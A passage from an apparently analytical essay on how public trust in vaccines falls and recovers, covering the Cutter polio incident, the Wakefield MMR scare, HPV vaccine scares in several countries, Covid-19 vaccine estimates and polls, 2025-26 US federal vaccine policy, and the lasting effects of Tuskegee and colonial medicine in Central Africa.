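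Fear also faded as the summer went on. Among parents of children aged six to nine, the group first in line, 59 percent of those interviewed before 17 July had vaccinated a child or expected to. Among those interviewed later, it was 72 percent. When asked about the delays, 44 percent of the public mentioned the danger without prompting. But only a third blamed anybody, including 9 percent who blamed the federal government, 6 percent who blamed Cutter and 12 percent who blamed an unnamed "they".

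### Why polio vaccination resumed so quickly

Parents were terrified of polio. The United States had 38,000 cases in 1954, according to *'Salk Hops'* (Mawdsley, 2016), a history of teenage polio campaigners. Michigan Public (2021) reports that people widely understood at the time that the disease was a much greater threat than the vaccine.

Officials also gave parents good reason to return to the vaccine. They stopped every manufacturer's vaccine within two weeks of the first reports, found the fault, admitted their own part in it and changed the tests. The new testing rules fit Eiser and White's finding that standing policies raise trust more than single events do. But these officials had a real fault they could fix, which a regulator dealing with a false rumour does not.

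Americans' trust in government, which was far higher in the 1950s than it is now, also helped, as did gentle press coverage. *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021), a post on the sociology blog Just the Social Facts, reviewed The New York Times from the spring of 1955 and found that its stories played down the concerns. When the California Medical Association condemned almost everything about how the programme was handled, the paper covered it in five sentences. The public may have stayed calm partly because people did not hear the worst of it.

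Distrust may have lasted longer in places close to the harm. *A Vaccination Scar*, by Fairley, Jones and Rosé, compares counties where someone caught polio after a Cutter injection with counties where nobody did. Between 1968 and 1978, the affected counties were 19 percentage points more likely to record a flu death among children under five. They were also 9 points more likely to record a death from measles, mumps or rubella, but that gap was too uncertain to rule out chance.

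The flu result is statistically the stronger of the two, but it is hard to interpret as a sign of mistrust. American doctors did not routinely vaccinate healthy young children against flu until the 2000s, so parents in those counties had little to refuse. Something else about the affected places probably explains the result. Lasting mistrust is plausible, since other work has found it after medical abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, but this is weak evidence for it.

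### Wakefield and MMR

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in The Lancet about 12 children with bowel and developmental problems. It suggested a possible link between autism and MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield told reporters that he favoured giving the three vaccines separately. Large studies then found no link between MMR and autism. The journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had taken undisclosed money from a lawyer preparing to sue the manufacturers. The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off the medical register.

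Health officials kept recommending MMR throughout the scare and refused to offer separate vaccines for free. They were right about the science. But the scare began only two years after ministers had to abandon their assurances about British beef, and in late 2001 the prime minister, Tony Blair, would not say whether his baby son had received the MMR vaccine.

*Dynamic Modeling of Vaccinating Behavior as a Function of Individual Beliefs* summarises the research into why parents refused the vaccine. Parents most often mentioned bad publicity and a lack of unbiased information from health professionals. Some did not believe the government, and others feared that family doctors, who earned extra money for meeting vaccination targets, had personal reasons for promoting the vaccine. As with GM food, many of these doubts were about motives, so more safety data would not have settled them.

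MMR uptake among English two-year-olds fell by about 12 points over several years. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children*, which used British patient records, reports a smaller drop, from 93 percent in 1993-98 to 87 percent in 1999-2004, partly because six-year averages obscure the lowest year. Uptake started to recover around 2004, the year Deer published his first findings and most of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the suggestion of a link to autism. The full retraction of Wakefield's paper came later, so it could not have started the recovery.

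According to *Measles resurgence in England* (Hani, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026), the country had several measles outbreaks from 2000 to 2013, largely among children who had missed vaccination. In 2013 health officials ran a catch-up campaign for 10 to 16-year-olds, many of whom had been toddlers at the height of the scare. By the end of 2014 the UK had stopped measles from circulating continuously, and in 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed that the UK had eliminated it. The share of English five-year-olds with a first dose reached 95 percent for the first time in 2016-17, nearly two decades after the paper that started the scare.

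### Japan withdraws its recommendation

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sexual contact and causes almost all cervical cancer. In Japan about 10,000 women a year develop the disease and 3,000 die of it, according to *Web-Based Video Intervention and Associated Factors*. The government began paying for the vaccine in 2010, and 70 to 80 percent of girls aged 12 to 16 were vaccinated.

*Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Japan's HPV vaccination program collapsed. In March 2013 the Asahi Shimbun reported on a teenager who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after her injection. Other newspapers ran similar stories, and parents formed a victims' group with the support of politicians, doctors and lawyers. In May the government's vaccine safety committee examined the cases and found no sign that the vaccine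 was responsible, but in June the government suspended its active recommendation of the vaccine.

Eligible girls could still get the vaccine through the national programme, but uptake fell below 1 percent within a year. Many parents must have concluded that the government would not have stopped recommending a safe vaccine.

The committee nearly reversed its decision that December, when it classified the girls' symptoms as a "functional somatic syndrome", meaning real symptoms with no physical cause that doctors could find. One headline reported the committee as saying that the symptoms were all in the girls' heads, and the plan stalled. The same thing happened repeatedly for years. Officials restored the recommendation in April 2022 and offered free catch-up doses to women who had missed theirs. Modelling studies estimate about 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer due to the drop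 in uptake.

Scheele suspended polio vaccination as a precaution, and the Japanese committee did the same with the active recommendation of the HPV vaccine. The American suspension ended once manufacturers had passed new tests. The Japanese committee had already found no fault with the vaccine, so there was nothing to fix and no test that could end the suspension. The longer it lasted, the more it looked like an admission that the vaccine was unsafe.

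By 2024 HPV vaccine uptake in Japan had recovered to 39 percent. *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan* attributes the slow recovery to longstanding scepticism and gaps in information, but also cites an Osaka study that found lower uptake in poorer neighbourhoods and those with worse access to clinics.

### Ireland and Denmark

Denmark's HPV vaccine scare began with critical newspaper stories in 2013 and grew much worse in March 2015, when TV2 broadcast a documentary about young women who believed the vaccine had made them ill. Danish newspapers ran 140 negative articles about the vaccine in 2014 and 1,329 in 2015. In Ireland, parents' groups spread similar stories on social media, which the health service was not yet using, and took part in a television documentary in December 2015. One group exchanged conference speakers with campaigners in Japan and Denmark. European regulators found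 that the syndromes blamed on the vaccine were no more common than expected among vaccinated girls.

Neither government withdrew its recommendation. In 2017 the Irish Cancer Society formed an alliance of about three dozen health and welfare organisations. The health service learned through a consultation that parents wanted time to look into the vaccine, so schools began sending a leaflet home each April, months before the autumn injections. Health professionals and science teachers, whom parents said they trusted, received fact sheets. The best-known advocate was Laura Brennan, a young woman with cervical cancer who campaigned for the vaccine until she died in 2019.

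Denmark's health agency, cancer society and medical association ran a campaign for HPV vaccination from May 2017 to February 2019. They used Facebook heavily, aimed some material at parents who had put off the decision to vaccinate, and published stories of women who had had cervical cancer or its precursors.

Uptake recovered almost completely in Denmark and about halfway in Ireland. The campaigns are the most likely reason, but the alarming stories were also fading, and there was no country without a campaign to compare them with. Ellingson and her colleagues also relied on experts who had worked on the national vaccination programmes and may be inclined to credit the campaigns.

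Brazil offers the best evidence for the advice that officials should respond to a vaccine scare within days. In 2014 girls in two states fell ill after HPV vaccination, with headaches, fainting and, in some cases, paralysed legs. In São Paulo, specialists examined them promptly and found that the illness was psychological in origin. The girls recovered, and uptake there did not suffer in the long run. In Acre, a poor state in the Amazon, nobody filed an official report until 2018, and uptake fell from 100 percent in 2015 to 42 percent in 2023. The two states differ in many other ways, and a prompt response is not always enough. Colombia's health institute reported within about a year that an outbreak of fainting among schoolgirls was psychological, but uptake still fell from over 90 percent to 6 percent.

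Of these cases, HPV vaccination comes closest to Amodei's test because it prevents a cancer. In 2020 Swedish researchers reported that women vaccinated before age 17 had 88 percent less cervical cancer than unvaccinated women. Danish uptake was already recovering by then. Parents came back because people they trusted promised that the vaccine would prevent cancer, before anyone had measured whether it did.

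### The success paradox

An effective vaccine removes the disease, and with it the evidence that anyone needs the vaccine. Other technologies mostly lack this problem, which public health researchers sometimes call the success paradox.

Suppose a parent considers only their own child. Vaccination is worth it if

*v* < *c* × *h*

where *v* is the risk of serious harm the parent attributes to the vaccine, *c* is the chance that an unvaccinated child catches the disease, and *h* is the chance of serious harm to a child who does. Before there was a measles vaccine, nearly every British child caught measles, so *c* was close to 1. If *h* is 1 in 1,000, the parent should accept any vaccine with a risk below 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that widespread vaccination has cut *c* to 1 in 1,000. The vaccine is exactly as safe as before, but it is worth having only if the parent puts its risk below one in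 a million. A rumour can easily push an estimate above that.

England and Wales recorded 693,803 measles cases in 1955, the peak year, according to *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*. In 1998, the year of Wakefield's paper, laboratories confirmed 56. By then, few young parents had ever seen a child seriously ill with measles.

The formula also predicts that scares limit themselves. As uptake falls, measles returns, *c* rises and vaccination becomes worthwhile again, but only after some children have fallen ill. Measles spreads so easily that the WHO recommends 95 percent coverage with two doses, so even a modest drop in coverage is enough to cause outbreaks. The calculation leaves out the benefit to other people's children, and most parents never make it. The British parents who refused MMR talked mostly about whom to believe. The low risk from measles made it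 easier to act on their doubts but did not cause them.

People can quickly forget the danger of a disease, as they did with polio. American cases fell from 38,000 in 1954 to 5,400 in 1957, and Mawdsley found that many people already thought the disease was beaten. By 1957, only 19 percent of teenagers had received all three recommended vaccine doses, and 30 percent had received none. A third of new paralytic cases were in people aged 15 or over.

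The benefit of HPV vaccination is invisible from the start, because the cancers it prevents would have appeared decades later and no woman can know that she was spared one. Irish and Danish campaigners responded by showing people women who had developed these cancers. The benefit of a cure would be easier to see, since patients who recover know that they were ill, and this counts in Amodei's favour.

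The Covid-19 vaccines are a likelier cause of the decline in Woods's figures than the paradox. Americans may have stopped calling vaccination extremely important because they stopped seeing the diseases, without losing faith in institutions, but most of the decline came after 2019, and memories of measles do not fade that abruptly.

### Uptake and confidence

Vaccine uptake can differ from the confidence people express in surveys. In January 1957 about three-quarters of American adults told Gallup that they approved of the polio vaccine without reservation, and about 2 percent disapproved. Approval hardly varied with education, but 19 percent of college graduates had been vaccinated, compared with 7 percent of people who had not finished high school. Even among those who did not plan to get the vaccine, 73 percent thought that all young adults should.

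Most of these people did not need persuading, and better access would have raised uptake. Doctors charged $3 to $5 an injection, and some opposed free clinics. One Connecticut medical society threatened to expel members who gave the vaccine for free.

Mandates can also help vaccine acceptance recover, but they sometimes cause anger. In 2018 France raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from 3 to 11. *Global declines in vaccine confidence from 2015 to 2022* (Wiegand, Eagan and colleagues) cites evidence that the law probably increased acceptance in the short term. Over time, more French adults felt relieved to have been vaccinated, but more also felt angry about it.

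One study surveyed people in 55 countries on whether vaccines are safe, effective and important for children. The share who considered them important fell in 46 countries between the surveys before 2020 and those after it. It fell in Denmark and Ireland, although HPV uptake had recovered in both. In Japan it fell by 31 points as the government was restoring its HPV recommendation. The surveys asked adults in general about vaccines in general, so they cannot show what the parents of 12-year-olds thought about HPV vaccination. But they suggest that a recovery in uptake may not mean a recovery in trust. Confidence in vaccines is also not quite the same as trust in the companies and officials behind them.

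### Coverage in 2026

England's MMR coverage is falling again, this time without a new scare like the one Andrew Wakefield started. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026), 87.9 percent of two-year-olds had had a first dose in the year to March 2026, a point lower than the year before and 3.7 points below the 2016-17 peak. Among five-year-olds, 92.1 percent had had a first dose and 83.8 percent had had both doses.

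Measles has also returned. The UK lost its elimination status, regained it in 2021 after Covid restrictions halted transmission, and then lost it again. Hani and her colleagues counted 2,821 confirmed cases in England between October 2023 and September 2024, the largest outbreak in two decades. More than 92 percent of the patients had no recorded vaccination, and 63 percent lived in the poorest two-fifths of neighbourhoods. One teenager with other health problems died.

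Hani and her colleagues attribute the decline in childhood vaccination to poor access to services, disruption during the pandemic and hesitancy, but do not say how much each contributed. The gap between more and less deprived areas suggests that access is a large part of it. In the 30 most deprived local authorities, 84.3 percent of two-year-olds had had a first dose, compared with 91.0 percent in the 30 least deprived. A catch-up drive in 2023-24, which included school sessions and community clinics, delivered an estimated 180,000 extra doses and helped the groups with the lowest coverage most. In January 2026 the health service moved the second dose forward from the age of three years and four months to 18 months, in the hope that more children would get it.

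The government has pointed out that coverage at age five has stabilised. *Parents urged to vaccinate children at the right time to protect them* (2026) gives two-dose figures of 83.9, 83.7 and 83.8 percent for the past three years and attributes this partly to catch-up work. But most of those five-year-olds had their first dose in 2021 or 2022. Coverage at age two reflects more recent vaccination, and unless the two-year-olds catch up, their lower coverage will appear in the figures for five-year-olds in 2028-29.

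## Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines provide a closer test of Amodei's claim than any other technology. Scientists had them ready within a year of identifying the virus. A year later, more than half the world's population had taken at least one dose, and researchers soon estimated how many deaths the vaccines had prevented. Yet confidence in vaccines fell in most of the countries surveyed both before and after 2020.

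### Counting deaths that did not happen

Nobody can count the people a vaccine saved, so researchers model what would have happened without it. The best-known estimate is from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley et al., 2022), which covered 185 countries and territories, but not China, up to 8 December 2021. The researchers divided each population by age and by whether people were susceptible, infected or temporarily immune, and included the actual pace of vaccination. They worked out how easily the virus must have been spreading to cause the deaths each country recorded, then reran the model with the same ease of spread but no vaccines and compared the number of deaths.

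The difference was 14.4 million deaths. Many countries undercount Covid deaths, so Watson and his colleagues repeated the calculation using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

The weak point is the assumption that the virus would have spread just as easily without vaccines. Many governments relaxed restrictions in 2021 because people had been vaccinated. In the model, they relax them even without vaccines, and millions die. In reality, governments would probably have kept some restrictions and people would have been more careful, so part of the vaccines' benefit was an earlier return to normal life. Watson and his colleagues did not adjust for this because nobody can predict how people would have behaved.

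Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, used simple multiplication instead of simulating an epidemic. For each age group,

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have caught Covid × risk of death if infected × effectiveness against death

Ioannidis and his colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines had saved 2.5 million lives by October 2024, adding up the lives saved in every group and period. For example, about 275 million people in their sixties had a dose without having caught the virus and before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021. They assumed that without vaccines all of these people would have caught Omicron and 0.169 percent would have died, and that the vaccines prevented half of those deaths, or about 232,000. Changing one assumption at a time moves the total between 1.4 and 4.0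 million.

Their method gives about 1.1 million for the period before Omicron, less than a tenth of Watson's lower figure. They assumed that only a fifth of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus by November 2021, and that infection was less deadly than in Watson's model. They also left out unvaccinated people protected by other people's vaccinations, but this explains little of the gap, because Watson and his colleagues attributed 79 percent of their higher estimate to direct protection. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* proves that a count limited to direct protection is a minimum, provided that vaccinating some people does not put others at greater risk.

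A third team estimated that vaccines averted 2.4 million deaths in 141 countries in the first eight months alone, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. The true total probably lies between Ioannidis's and Watson's estimates. Even by the low estimates, the benefit was very large, and Ioannidis and his colleagues estimated that recognised side effects caused about one death for every hundred averted.

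Nadella says AI's benefits must be spread evenly, but the vaccines' benefits were not. In Ioannidis's estimate, 90 percent of the people saved were 60 or older. People under 30, about half the world's population, made up less than 0.1 percent of those saved. In Watson's higher estimate, vaccines prevented 8 million deaths in rich countries and about 180,000 in the poorest ones. The difference arose mostly because few vaccines reached the poorest countries.

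### What happened to confidence

The Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group that tracks opinion on vaccines, has the widest data. Wiegand and colleagues compared its 2015-19 surveys with those from 2021-22, which together covered 165,729 people. The share who called vaccines important for children fell in 46 of 55 countries. The share who called them safe fell in 24, rose in 4 and showed no clear change in 27. The share who called them effective fell in 22 and rose in 5. More people seem to have doubted whether children need vaccines than whether vaccines work.

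Some of the falls are suspiciously large. Agreement that vaccines are important for children dropped by about 46 points in both South Korea and Papua New Guinea. The project interviewed some people by telephone or in person and recruited others from online volunteer panels. A change of method between surveys may have exaggerated some drops, but it is unlikely to explain declines in 46 countries.

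Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that confidence in vaccines fell, but both are weak. Researchers at the University of Portsmouth (2022) surveyed 739 adults in the winter of 2019 and 270 in 2022, and found much lower confidence in the later group. The two groups were different people, and Alessandro Siani, who led the work, advised taking the comparison "with a grain of salt". Nearly one in four participants also said their confidence had fallen since 2020. This finding doesn't rely on comparing different people, but it does depend on participants' memory.

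A much larger American study, described in CIDRAP's *Americans' trust in doctors, hospitals plunged during pandemic, survey suggests*, surveyed 443,455 people online over 24 rounds. Trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. The participants were volunteers, not a random sample, and the survey began during the first wave, when the public was probably unusually grateful to hospitals. The researchers could not determine what caused the fall. Among 200 participants with very low trust who explained why, the most common complaint was that doctors and hospitals put money before patients.

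Polls with better samples give a less dramatic picture. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that 74 to 78 percent of Americans trusted health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, in every poll from 2022 to early 2025. If the pandemic damaged trust in the CDC, either most of the damage happened before 2022 or this question was too general to detect it.

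### How much of the American decline came before Covid

Gallup has asked Americans about childhood vaccination four times since 2001.

| Answer | 2001 | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinating children is extremely important | 64% | 54% | 58% | 40% |
| It is extremely or very important | 94% | 84% | 84% | 69% |
| Vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent | 6% | 9% | 11% | 20% |

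The share answering "extremely important" fell 24 points, 6 of them before 2020 and 18 after. The combined share answering "extremely" or "very important" fell 25 points, 10 of them before Covid. So Woods is right that the decline is long, but most of it came in the last five years. Gallup did not ask the question between 2019 and 2024, so we cannot tell from its figures whether opinion fell during the vaccine rollout or later.

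The Harvard polls asked a different question in some of the missing years. The share of Americans who called childhood vaccines very safe rose from 54 percent in 2019 to 70 percent in 2022. This rise is the best evidence from the pandemic in Amodei's favour, because it came while Covid vaccines were saving the most American lives. But most of the gain disappeared within four years, as the figure fell to 63 percent in 2025 and 57 percent in 2026. Not every recent poll shows a decline. *America Speaks on Vaccines*, from the medical research advocacy group Research!America, found 78 percent at least somewhat confident in vaccine safety in 2026, up 4 points in a year.

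### Where confidence rose

Confidence did rise in some places. Agreement that vaccines are important for children rose in China, India and Mexico, and agreement that they are safe rose by about 12 points in France. Joi (2025), in *Did the pandemic increase vaccine confidence?*, reports on a study of 90 countries that used the Vaccine Confidence Project's data. Between 2019 and 2022, confidence rose in several regions, including the poorer countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, where it had been falling. More people in Europe and Central Asia came to see vaccines as compatible with their beliefs.

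Fuqiang Cui, who helped lead the study, suggested that Latin Americans valued vaccines more because Covid had killed so many of them. This would support Amodei's view, since people who urgently needed the benefit would have noticed it. But Argentina and Brazil are among the 46 countries where the share of people who called vaccines important for children fell, and Peru, which had one of the world's highest death rates, showed no clear change. China had the largest rise on that question, although it had kept almost all of its people from catching the virus before Omicron. Cui and his colleagues also credit national vaccination programmes and their public messages.

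### Why a successful vaccine lost support

Heidi Larson, the anthropologist who founded the Vaccine Confidence Project, has led a newer survey of 70 countries. She told Finnegan (2025, *How COVID reshaped attitudes to vaccination*) that many people resented mandates and other Covid rules and directed that resentment at vaccines. She estimated that half or more of the problems around vaccination have nothing to do with vaccines themselves.

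Mandates got people vaccinated. In a 2022 survey of Americans aged 18 to 30, government policy was the strongest outside influence on the decision whether to get vaccinated, according to Boston University's *Big Majority of Young Adults Are Pro-COVID Vaccine*. Mandates may also have reduced support for compulsory vaccination. The share of Americans who told Gallup that government should require childhood vaccination fell from 62 percent in 2019 to 51 percent in 2024. In France, by contrast, more people came to think vaccines were safe, even though the government barred those without proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test from cafés and long-distance trains in 2021. However, French confidence had started very low, with 41 percent of people disagreeing in 2015 that vaccines were safe.

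Officials also promised too much. In July 2021 President Biden said on television that vaccinated people would not get Covid. The vaccines protected well against death, but their protection against infection was modest and faded quickly, and millions of vaccinated people soon fell ill. Ioannidis and his colleagues think such claims may have backfired by encouraging people to take more risks. The claims probably damaged trust as well, because anyone who caught Covid after two doses knew that officials had been wrong but couldn't tell whether the vaccine had kept them alive.

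In *How COVID turned America against science*, Blumenthal and Morone (2026) blame scientists for never explaining why their advice kept changing. Early on, researchers assumed that Covid behaved like flu. When they learned that people without symptoms could spread it, they changed their guidance on masks, but much of the public saw only a reversal. If Blumenthal and Morone are right, clear explanations at the time would have prevented some of the distrust. The PABE focus groups on GM food had also objected to officials who denied being uncertain.

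Party politics strongly affected attitudes to vaccines in the United States. President Trump's administration paid for the rapid development of the vaccines, but he accused the regulator of delaying them to hurt him in the 2020 election. Nine drug companies took out advertisements promising not to release a vaccine before it was proved safe. After the election, a crowd at one of his rallies booed him for mentioning his own vaccination. By 2024, 67 percent of Democrats told Gallup that childhood vaccination was extremely important, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. American politics is unlikely to explain the falls in confidence in vaccines in Ghana or South Korea, though.

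Misinformation also spread widely. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 46 percent of Americans had heard the false claim that Covid vaccines have killed more people than the virus, though that doesn't mean they believed it. The share who told Gallup they had heard a great deal about the possible disadvantages of childhood vaccines fell from 39 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2024, even as support for vaccination dropped. People may have become more willing to believe what they heard.

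Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) fits that reading. It found that nearly two-thirds of Americans had high confidence that childhood vaccines work, but only about half had high confidence in their safety testing, which ordinary people have to take on trust.

### Benefits that people could not see

As with the HPV vaccine, people could not know that a Covid vaccine had saved their lives. Estimates such as Watson's cannot make up for this, because people will believe an estimate only if they trust the modellers.

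ReachMD's *Study Highlights Persistent Mistrust in COVID-19 Vaccine Science and Its Implications* (2024) describes three annual surveys of Americans. People who had recently lost a close relative or friend to Covid were nearly four times as likely to trust the science behind the vaccines as people who had not. This does not prove that bereavement caused the difference, because families that lost someone were probably older and less healthy, and older people trusted the vaccines more anyway.

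If the effect is real, personal experience can build trust in science, which partly supports Amodei. But the bereaved had experienced the harm done by the disease, not a benefit from the vaccine. Their trust may have come from a sense of need, much as high energy bills made nuclear power more acceptable in Japan and Germany. Mistrust in the population as a whole changed little, from 36.1 percent in 2021 to 32.8 percent in 2022 and 36.2 percent in 2023, although the vaccines kept saving lives.

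### Younger and older people

Confidence fell further among people under 35 than among those aged 55 and over in most of the 55 countries. In the Netherlands and Denmark, it fell among the young and rose among the old on some questions. In the United States, *US Nationwide Polling* (2026), a survey of 8,040 adults, found that 30 percent of those aged 18 to 34 were not hesitant about vaccines, compared with 38 percent of those aged 35 to 64 and 55 percent of those over 65.

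An age effect could produce this gap, since Covid was far more dangerous to the old, so they gained most from the vaccines. A cohort effect could too, because Americans over 65 are old enough to remember polio or measles. Neither easily explains why the gap widened within a few years. That suggests the pandemic itself affected the young more, perhaps because they put up with mandates and closures even though the vaccines did little for their own survival.

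In the United States, however, middle-aged people may be more doubtful than the young. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 32 percent of adults aged 35 to 54 called childhood vaccination extremely important, compared with 42 percent of those under 35 and 46 percent of those over 55. The middle group was also the most likely to call vaccines more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. This fits Larson's view that many people aged 40 to 60 had never given vaccines much thought until Covid sent them online to look for information. Gallup's age groups are small, with only 172 people under 35, so the gap between young and middle-aged could be partly chance.

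Parents' vaccination choices have changed less than the views adults give pollsters. In a 2025 survey of parents by KFF and The Washington Post, 90 percent called the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine important for children in their community. About one parent in six had skipped or delayed at least one vaccine, and these parents were more likely to be Republican and under 35, according to the Black Belt News Network. If today's young adults keep their doubts when they have children, vaccination rates could fall long after the arguments about Covid end.

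### Federal vaccine policy and trust in the CDC

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose their replacements, saying he wanted to "re-establish public confidence", PhillyVoice reported. In January 2026 his department cut the list of vaccines recommended for every child and narrowed its advice on several, including those against flu, Covid, hepatitis A and hepatitis B, according to KFF. A federal judge blocked the changes in March, Axios (2026) reported.

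Kennedy's policy is an unusually clear test because officials changed the institution while the established childhood vaccines stayed the same. Shortly after he took office and again a year later, the Harvard polls asked Americans whether they trusted the CDC's health recommendations.

| Group | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
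| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

Trust in the CDC fell by 27 points in a year, after hardly changing for at least three years. It rose by only 4 points among Republicans, while most of the Democrats who had trusted the CDC stopped doing so. Some of the Democrats' fall is party loyalty, since their trust in the federal government as a whole also collapsed after Trump returned to office. But independents' trust fell by 30 points, and 68 percent of all adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much. Trust in state health agencies fell by 14 points and in local ones by 12, but both are now trusted much more than the CDC.

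Other polls also show a decline in trust, but they differ on which party trusts the CDC more. In February 2026, KFF (2026) found that 55 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans trusted the CDC for vaccine information, whereas the Harvard poll found more trust among Republicans. The Harvard question covered health advice in general, and many Republicans may like the agency's new leadership but still doubt its vaccine advice. In July, 56 percent of adults had little or no confidence in federal agencies' advice on the childhood vaccine schedule, according to KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026).

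Axios and the pollster Ipsos found that trust in the childhood vaccine schedule fell from 71 percent in June 2025 to 60 percent in March 2026. The government changed the schedule between the two polls, so part of the fall may reflect distrust of the new version. In the March poll, 35 percent had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, than in the CDC, while 8 percent had more confidence in the CDC. Many Americans seem to have shifted their trust to another institution without giving up on vaccines.

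On 10 August 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for fewer recommended childhood vaccines and for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot into three, and that pressed states to weaken their vaccine requirements (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*). British officials had refused to offer separate shots during the Wakefield scare. In October, KFF (2026) found that about half of American parents wrongly believed that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, although confidence in many long-established vaccines remained high among supporters of both parties. Parents who trust the vaccines but not the schedule may delay them, which leaves young children unprotected for longer.

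## Medical abuses and epidemics that lowered trust for decades

Americans' trust in the CDC fell by 27 points in a year, and it is too early to know whether it will recover. In older cases, economists have compared people whose communities suffered a medical abuse or an epidemic with similar people whose communities did not, and some of the differences they found lasted for half a century. Medicine improved enormously over the same period, so these cases are a hard test of Amodei's claim that benefits win trust back.

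### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with late-stage syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became available. The study ended only in 1972, when journalists exposed it. By then 28 of the men had died directly of syphilis, and 40 of their wives had caught it, according to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005). *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) corrects the usual account, noting that some of the men did receive penicillin and that Black-run institutions, including a local hospital, coordinated the work on the ground.

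In 2018 the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker published an estimate of how the 1972 disclosure affected Black men's health. They combined three comparisons: before and after 1972, older Black men and other groups, and places near Macon County and places far away. The comparison with distant Black men removes the effect of any unrelated nationwide rise in deaths among older Black men after 1972. The comparison with white men and Black women living nearby removes the effect of local changes that harmed everybody, such as worsening hospitals in Alabama. Alsan and Wanamaker attribute any remaining change, which is specific to older Black men who lived close to the victims, to the news.

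"Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men" found that older Black men saw doctors less often and died younger after the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed in 1972. Black men's life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, which would explain about 35 percent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

The method still can't rule out other things that affected older Black men near Macon County after 1972. For example, treatment for high blood pressure was spreading in those years, and if it reached Black men in the Deep South late, the figures would look much the same. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a critique in Econ Journal Watch, reexamined the data and found no credible evidence that the study raised Black men's death rate. It faulted the theory and the statistics, but accepted that such an abuse could plausibly have made Black people mistrust doctors. Carroll (2016), in *Did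 Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?*, warned that asserting a link without clear proof of cause "compounds mistrust". It is easier to believe that men avoided doctors than that doing so shortened their lives by a year and a half.

### Forced injections in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French military doctors led mobile teams through villages in Cameroon and in what are now Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo, looking for cases of sleeping sickness, a lethal disease that tsetse flies carry. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the teams forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to have blood tests and spinal taps. For years they injected people, sick or not, with atoxyl, an arsenic drug that blinded up to a fifth of patients. The French kept using it for a decade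 after other colonies had given it up, because it was cheap and easy to use. Later the teams injected whole villages with Lomidine, which was supposed to prevent the disease but didn't. It sometimes caused gangrene, and doctors thought it too dangerous for Europeans.

Lowes and Montero digitised thirty years of army records to work out how often the teams had visited each area, then matched the areas to household surveys from 1994 to 2014. Interviewers recorded which vaccines young children had received. In most of the countries they also offered adults a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV, and Lowes and Montero treat refusing it as a sign of mistrust in medicine.

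Comparing heavily and lightly visited areas could be misleading because the teams chose where to go. If they avoided hostile villages, for instance, the comparison would understate the harm. So Lowes and Montero used how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet as an *instrumental variable*, something that affected how often the teams came but should not otherwise affect whether people accept a blood test today. Women soak cassava at the water's edge, where tsetse flies live. Cassava also yields more calories per acre, so farmers clear less of the bush that shelters the flies. Areas that grew cassava therefore had more sleeping sickness and got more visits.

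The table shows the estimated effect of 15 years of visits, roughly the average. The brackets show the 95 percent margin of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome today | Simple comparison | Using cassava soil |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nine childhood vaccinations completed (average 53%) | 5.8 points lower (1.5 to 10.1 lower) | 12.6 points lower (27 lower to 2 higher) |
| Adults refusing the blood test (average 4.8%) | 5.4 points higher (2.6 to 8.2 higher) | 8.2 points higher (2.4 to 14.0 higher) |

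The blood test result is solid. The cassava estimate for vaccination is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and it shrinks to about 4 points if the calculation leaves out people's present education and wealth.

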